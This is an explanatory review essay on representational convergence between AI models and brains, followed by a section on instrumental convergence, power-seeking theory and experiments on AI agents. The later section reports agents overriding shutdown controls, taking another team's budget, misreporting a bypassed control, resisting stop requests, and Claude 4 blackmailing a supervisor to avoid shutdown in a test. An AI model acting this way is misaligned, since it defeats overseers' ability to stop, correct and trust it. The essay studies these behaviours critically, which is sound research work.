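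*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models can get a high neighbour score just because the collection is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are there, and two models may pick the same ones only because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, the two models make different but sensible choices: the image model finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

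When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data stayed stable as their collections grew. The score between image and language models also stayed stable if the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Missing information could explain some of this, because a language model has no information about the angle of a photograph if the caption doesn't mention it. But richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement.

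The link between a language model's ability and its alignment depends partly on the quality of the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that the tendency for better models to be more aligned levelled off in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. With Wikipedia captions, which are often short and noisy, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written for the purpose, and still 0.59 after a program had cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Performance on a mathematics test showed no significant relationship with alignment.

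With good captions, some pairs of image and language models scored above 0.3, about twice the highest score that Huh and colleagues had reported. That was higher than the scores for some models trained on pictures and captions together. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models scored about 0.5, which is a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1. The higher image-language scores probably still reflect mostly broad categories, since these samples also contained only 1,024 pictures.

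*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) identifies another source of noise. A picture has many possible captions, and language models differ in how consistently they represent those captions. Correcting for this changes which models rank as most aligned and how alignment appears to change with model size.

### Agreement on relations without agreement on distances

Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score covers only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA covers all items and depends on how similar they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes by adding a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. For each model, they joined the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, called a minimum spanning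 tree. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. The link score and the neighbour score ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that agreement on which items are related is global as well as local. But the two measures overlap considerably, because the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree's links. The result shows that agreement extends beyond what the ten-neighbour score measures, though perhaps not far beyond.

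The team then checked whether models also agree on distances. They kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and it is almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average agreement that remained was:

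| τ | Among neighbours | Among links in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter test lowers any imperfect score. Better evidence is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter. Models increasingly resemble railway maps that show the same connections at different lengths. You and colleagues found the same pattern with videos and with another way of measuring distance.

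Even close agreement might not mean that models have discovered the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For instance, two models trained on photographs of wolves in snow might agree with each other because both wrongly treat snow as part of what makes something a wolf.

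### Comparing models with human brains

If models are converging on an accurate representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, better models should also represent it more as brains do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out this prediction for models that are larger, learn a broader set of tasks, or handle several kinds of data.

The largest comparison is *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It used fMRI brain scans, which track changes in blood flow, recorded while four people each viewed about 25,000 photographs. The team gave the photographs to 594 image models and captions of them to 36 language models, then used CKA to compare each model's activity with activity in 180 regions of the cortex.

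Models that did better on standard tests tended to be more similar to the brain. The correlation between test performance and brain similarity was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for image models, so performance accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in brain similarity among language models and 28 per cent among image models. These correlations don't measure how closely any one model matches a brain.

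Shen and colleagues interpret this as convergent evolution and compare it to the camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods. They also followed several models through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before test scores did. In language models, similarity levelled off after about 10 per cent of training, when test scores had reached only about half their maximum. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability. The order can't establish that, because learning basic word meanings, for example, could raise brain similarity at once and test scores later. A better test would train a model while preventing it from becoming brain-like and see whether it still learns.

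The correlation of 0.89 is also less secure than it looks. Many of the 36 language models belong to a few families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so there are fewer than 36 independent cases. Larger models tend to perform better, and CKA can rise with size, so size may explain part of the correlation. The effect of size on CKA shrinks as the number of items grows, so it is probably less serious with 25,000 photographs than with 1,024. The people in the scanner were only looking at pictures, which reveals little about how brains handle language or reasoning. Some of the similarity may also come from training the models on human-made data.

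*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that image models that match the brain more closely also match each other more closely. This is consistent with convergence toward a common representation, although the models still differed considerably, even in how well they matched a single brain region.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

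Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer another explanation for the similarities. They propose that systems develop similar representations where their senses, goals, resources and surroundings overlap, and different ones where they don't. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but they don't see red. A network also has an Umwelt, made up of its design, its training data and the task it learns. The hypothesis is close to Barton and Barrett's argument that minds are tied to bodies.

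Bosch and colleagues contrast this with universality, the view that all capable systems converge on the same representations and that differences are mostly noise or signs of incomplete learning. In their view, a difference can be an adaptation. For example, sharp vision helps some hunters, but sharp images take more energy and time to process, so an animal that needs to notice a predator rushing towards it may do better with a blurrier image.

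Many differences look systematic. Mantis shrimps have 16 types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. Most image networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues attribute the strong similarities in recent studies partly to a narrow choice of models. People supplied the models' data, categories and designs, so the models and the human brain belong to one human-centred cluster.

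The examples from animals count against the strongest form of universality, but Huh and colleagues already accept that systems with different information can't fully converge. The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute unless researchers specify the relevant constraints before they measure, because almost any similarity could be explained by some overlap in constraints and almost any difference by some lack of overlap. The hypothesis also allows for a few universal representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal. The two sides mainly disagree about how much capable systems share, and whether they share more as they improve.

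Bosch and colleagues recommend studying a much wider range of data, tasks and designs, including smell, echolocation and other species. The two views would then predict different results:

| Experiment | Universality predicts | The Umwelt hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Train increasingly capable networks on bat echoes or insect vision, without human labels | They become more like human-centred models | They form clusters of their own |
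| Give more data and capacity to networks with the same inputs but different tasks | Their differences shrink | Some differences remain |
| Push a specialised network's representation towards that of a more capable general one | Its performance on its own task stays the same or improves | Its performance on its own task gets worse |
| Compare several networks with a bee's brain | The most capable network matches best | The network with the most bee-like senses and tasks matches best |

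So far, the evidence fits the limited claim that systems that learn from human-made material come to share broad categories and some relations between items. Both views can accept this claim.

### Reading the concepts of an unfamiliar system

The disagreement affects how easily people could find out what an unfamiliar AI system has learned. Huh and colleagues expect a simple function to translate between two aligned systems. If universality is right, researchers could match a few hundred familiar concepts in the new system, fit a translation and use it to read the rest. They might not even need the matched examples. More capable systems should also be easier to read, because their representations would be closer to the common one.

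If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, a translation would work only where the system's training overlaps with human experience. A system that monitors computer networks might distinguish kinds of traffic for which people have no words. Koepke and colleagues quote Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. Before translating, researchers would need to know what data the system receives, what it can do and what its training rewarded. A translation could also fail without anyone noticing, because it might always return the nearest human concept, however poor the match. Researchers can check for this by altering the activity that supposedly represents a concept and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes as expected.

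The results so far suggest that even for a familiar subject like cars, a translation between an image model and a language model would probably identify the general category more reliably than the distinctions each model makes within it. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. The remaining dimensions may be largely noise or may contain information that the other system lacks.

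Richens and colleagues' method recovers what an agent's choices imply about the consequences of its actions. It doesn't require translating the agent's internal activity, so it could work even if a company kept its model's weights secret. But researchers have to describe the possible states and set suitable goals. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly may also know more than its choices reveal. And because the researchers supply the goals, the method can't show what the agent would pursue by itself.

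## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in animals and AI agents

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. If it's right, we could predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for a version of the thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for another in 2012.

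Bostrom's definition, which Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, covers anything that improves an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Staying in existence is the most obvious candidate, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been destroyed. Other candidates include acquiring resources and information, keeping options open, and preventing anyone from changing the agent's goals. Omohundro expected AI systems to have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers explicitly built them otherwise, as Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*

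On this view, capable agents tend toward self-preservation. Animal behavior appears to confirm this, because crows, octopuses and bees all avoid danger and gather food.

### Why animals are weak evidence

Many organisms protect themselves and seek resources without reasoning. Bacteria swim away from some poisons, and seedlings grow towards light. Natural selection produces these responses directly, because organisms that survive and find resources usually leave more descendants. The thesis is instead about agents that protect themselves because doing so helps them reach a goal.

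The exceptions to self-preservation also suggest that it came from selection. Boudry and Friederich mention social insects that die defending their hive and parents that risk their lives for their young. Many octopuses die after breeding once. In these cases survival gives way to reproduction, as we would expect if selection for reproduction produced the drive to survive.

Animals also provide less varied evidence than the number of species suggests. A crow and an octopus live very differently, but in both lineages selection favored traits that increased the number of descendants. The thesis concerns agents with widely different final goals, so a thousand species that avoid death are closer to one test of it than to a thousand.

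Better evidence would come from animals that preserve or acquire something for a purpose evolution did not prepare them for. The closest example is the ravens that kept a stone to open a box later, although they may only have learned to associate the stone with food.

### Competition and domestication

Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, have argued that machines have no reason to want dominance because they did not evolve. Dan Hendrycks replied in 2023 that AI systems do undergo natural selection. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems also differ, some succeed more than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems. Natural selection usually produces selfish animals, so Hendrycks expects competition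 to produce selfish AI.

Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion follows only for blind selection.

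AI development also differs from typical biological evolution because companies borrow ideas from one another, which merges their lineages, and because engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small random changes.

The comparison with dogs is persuasive, but domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how lethal they are. Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. If developers choose agents mainly for finishing tasks, they could unintentionally favour agents that keep working when someone wants them to stop. Darwin called this kind of unintended selection by breeders "unconscious selection".

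An AI system that understood how developers were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, so the argument can't explain how selection made it selfish. Their reply answers Hendrycks, but they deliberately set aside the possibility that selfish behaviour could come from reasoning about goals.

They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could favour survival and resource-gathering much as it does in wild animals. But highly intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would still not be blind.

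### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the argument from goals mathematically. For example, an agent might have two possible actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other keeps it on and lets it choose one of three end states, where it will stay. Only the rewards for these four outcomes count.

Suppose we don't know the rewards and treat them as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best one time in four, and staying on is best three times in four. If staying on leads to n end states instead of three,

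P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1).

With 99 end states, the probability is 99 per cent.

The argument also works by counting arrangements of rewards instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues extended this idea to larger environments. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with a copy of every option that another action offers, and perhaps more, then the first action is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

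Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3 if the agent cares only about the long run.

In their *Pac-Man* example, the game ends in one fixed state if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states therefore favour staying alive, even when those rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

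More power isn't always better for a particular goal. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. But the first action is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees the full state and always chooses optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so brief gains before shutdown don't count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in real tasks often can't see the full state and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Designers also try to choose good rewards, so in practice there is no reason to treat every arrangement of rewards as equally likely.

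### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards over time. His agents have preferences over final outcomes, about which he assumes almost nothing. If one action makes available every prospect that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that stays on can generally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, or it can act and get a different one.

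Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking by power can predict which of two such choices an agent with random goals is more likely to make. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of influence:

| Influence | Chance of avoiding the one bad outcome, if the other three are good | Chance of getting the one good outcome, if the other three are bad |
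|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| Raise one outcome to 50% and leave the others at about 17% each | 83% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of influence, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. We can't say which kind gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be well placed to achieve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of dominating everyone else, and less so for agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want. Even an agent that could dominate might not try if it already expected to do well or if trying meant giving up too much.

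### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An AI agent that cared about human welfare might likewise choose not to pursue power it could use.

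The claim that agents would avoid shutdown is also much weaker than the claim that they would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad's most effective objection replaces the single shutdown state in the example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten Dreamland states and three ordinary end states, the best outcome is in Dreamland 10 times in 13, or about 77 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever. If that were true, developers would have an easy alternative to shutdown. If it is false because an agent would regard all ten states as much the same, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

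A defender could count only outcomes that the agent values differently, but that requires knowing something about its goals.

Thorstad also argues that rearranged rewards are irrelevant unless training could easily have produced them. There are many ways to harm an old woman at a crossing and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later tried to include training in the theory by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would make it behave optimally in training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that networks generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

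These objections show that counting possible goals can't replace evidence about the goals that training produces. Thorstad's own evidence about those goals is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a model's answer may not match its behaviour. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents have world models, but this doesn't settle the matter either, since an agent could predict its shutdown without preferring to avoid it.

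### Shortcuts under controlled conditions

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured what AI agents do when breaking a rule would help them finish a task. It tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall or completing an analysis before a computer shut down. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or overriding a shutdown control. Software checked the final state of each system, so the main results did not depend on the agents' accounts.

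Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. There were 210 runs per condition, and the total and reported differences imply these counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
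| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes plus existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate combines quite different kinds of behaviour. In 18 of the 86 runs, the agent had permission to take the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the approved route was open, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2 per cent. Blocking the approved route increased the rate far more than raising the stakes did.

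The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 could not complete the budget task by the approved route, so it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Another model, GLM-5.1, took the other team's credits.

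The agents usually tried to follow the rules first. A review of the 86 runs confirmed that the agent took a shortcut aimed at the task in 83, and in 74 of those it had already tried the approved route. When the team repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18.

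Some agents misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, changed a control and then reported that it had avoided bypassing it. This shows why Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence about behaviour, though it doesn't prove deliberate deception.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Only some of their tasks threatened anything like the agent's continued operation, so the 5.1 per cent figure does not measure how often agents acted to preserve themselves.

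### Requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown more directly by inserting a request to stop into recorded programming sessions and observing how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that showed whether the request came from its trusted operator. Continuing with the task counted as non-compliance.

The sessions came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which records developers working with AI. The team took 50 tasks or sessions from each and tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each session, for 63,000 tests. Non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

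The averages hide large differences between models. The last column comes from a smaller set of tests in which the agents could not verify the request:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench without verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
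| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

An agent can sensibly ignore an unverified request to stop, because a stranger might have planted it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding stop requests in files and data that the agents read during a task, and the correct response was to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. When requests are unverified, a high rate of non-compliance may therefore partly reflect caution about who sent them.

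Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts unusually often in *Instrumental Choices* but rarely resisted a stop request. If one general drive for power caused both behaviours, we would expect a model that scores high on one test to score high on the other. This evidence comes from only one model and two very different tests, but it is a reason not to treat shortcuts and shutdown resistance as a single trait.

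The study is also limited to software work, and it measures what agents do after a request arrives, not whether they would try to prevent anyone from sending it. The agents were working on tasks that someone else had set. Biyani and colleagues note that agents that acquired misaligned goals in training might resist more.

### Explaining the behaviour

Unclear or unverified instructions explain much of the apparent resistance. Verification reduced Fable 5's resistance rate on Terminal-Bench from 23 per cent to zero. In an earlier experiment, which Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next step would shut the model down. Three of the most capable models kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but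 only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in all three models tested.

Confusion can't explain all of the non-compliance, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may be less serious than they sound, because in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses there, the agent accepted the request but chose the option to postpone.

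Many of the remaining cases are consistent with persistence at a task. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In all three settings, agents complied most often when told that their task had been cancelled. An agent trying only to keep running should have resisted cancellation too. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* likewise took far more shortcuts when they could not finish by the approved route. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce this persistence without giving the agent any concern for its own future.

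It is harder to tell whether the agents reason from a goal or are just persistent. When the shortcut was permitted, agents took it in 17 runs where it helped with the task and in only one where it didn't. They seem to respond to what an action achieves, as the instrumental convergence thesis requires, but a learned habit of using whatever gets a task finished would produce the same difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also note that pursuing a useful means to one task doesn't show that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means.

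In the DeepMind follow-up, resistance also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown would erase them and a more capable system would then replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more. The models may have complied because they expected their replacement to do the work, or only because being given a reason made the instruction clearer.

Models may also reproduce patterns from human writing, which includes many stories about people and machines fighting to survive. Any resemblance to animals would then be partly inherited from humans rather than convergent. Thorstad describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario resembles a thriller,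 so the model may have been continuing a familiar story. But existential framing did not increase shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, so dramatic language alone doesn't reliably produce such behaviour.

The evidence best supports a mixture of task persistence and uncertainty about instructions, with some sensitivity to what is useful. It provides little support for a general drive to survive in these models. Experiments could separate the explanations more clearly:

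| Change to the experiment | If agents reason from the task's goal | If agents have a habit of persisting | If agents copy human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task equally well | They accept shutdown | They still tend to carry on | Resistance depends on how much the scene resembles familiar stories |
| Shutting down is the best way to achieve the goal | They shut down | They tend to keep working | The same |
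| The task is complete before the request arrives | They stop | They stop | They may still resist if the scene resembles a survival story |
| Developers retrain the model without stories of resistance to shutdown | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

Clear, verified instructions in every version would rule out confusion. Researchers would also need to vary the agents' final goals widely, because a result from one kind of task can't show that many goals lead to self-preservation.

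The best test of convergence would use agents that learned to pursue very different goals in simulated worlds, without any human text. If most of them avoided a kind of shutdown they had never encountered in training, that would be good evidence for the thesis. The shutdown would have to be new to them because an agent that earned less reward whenever it was switched off could learn to avoid shutdown directly, much as animals evolve a fear of predators.
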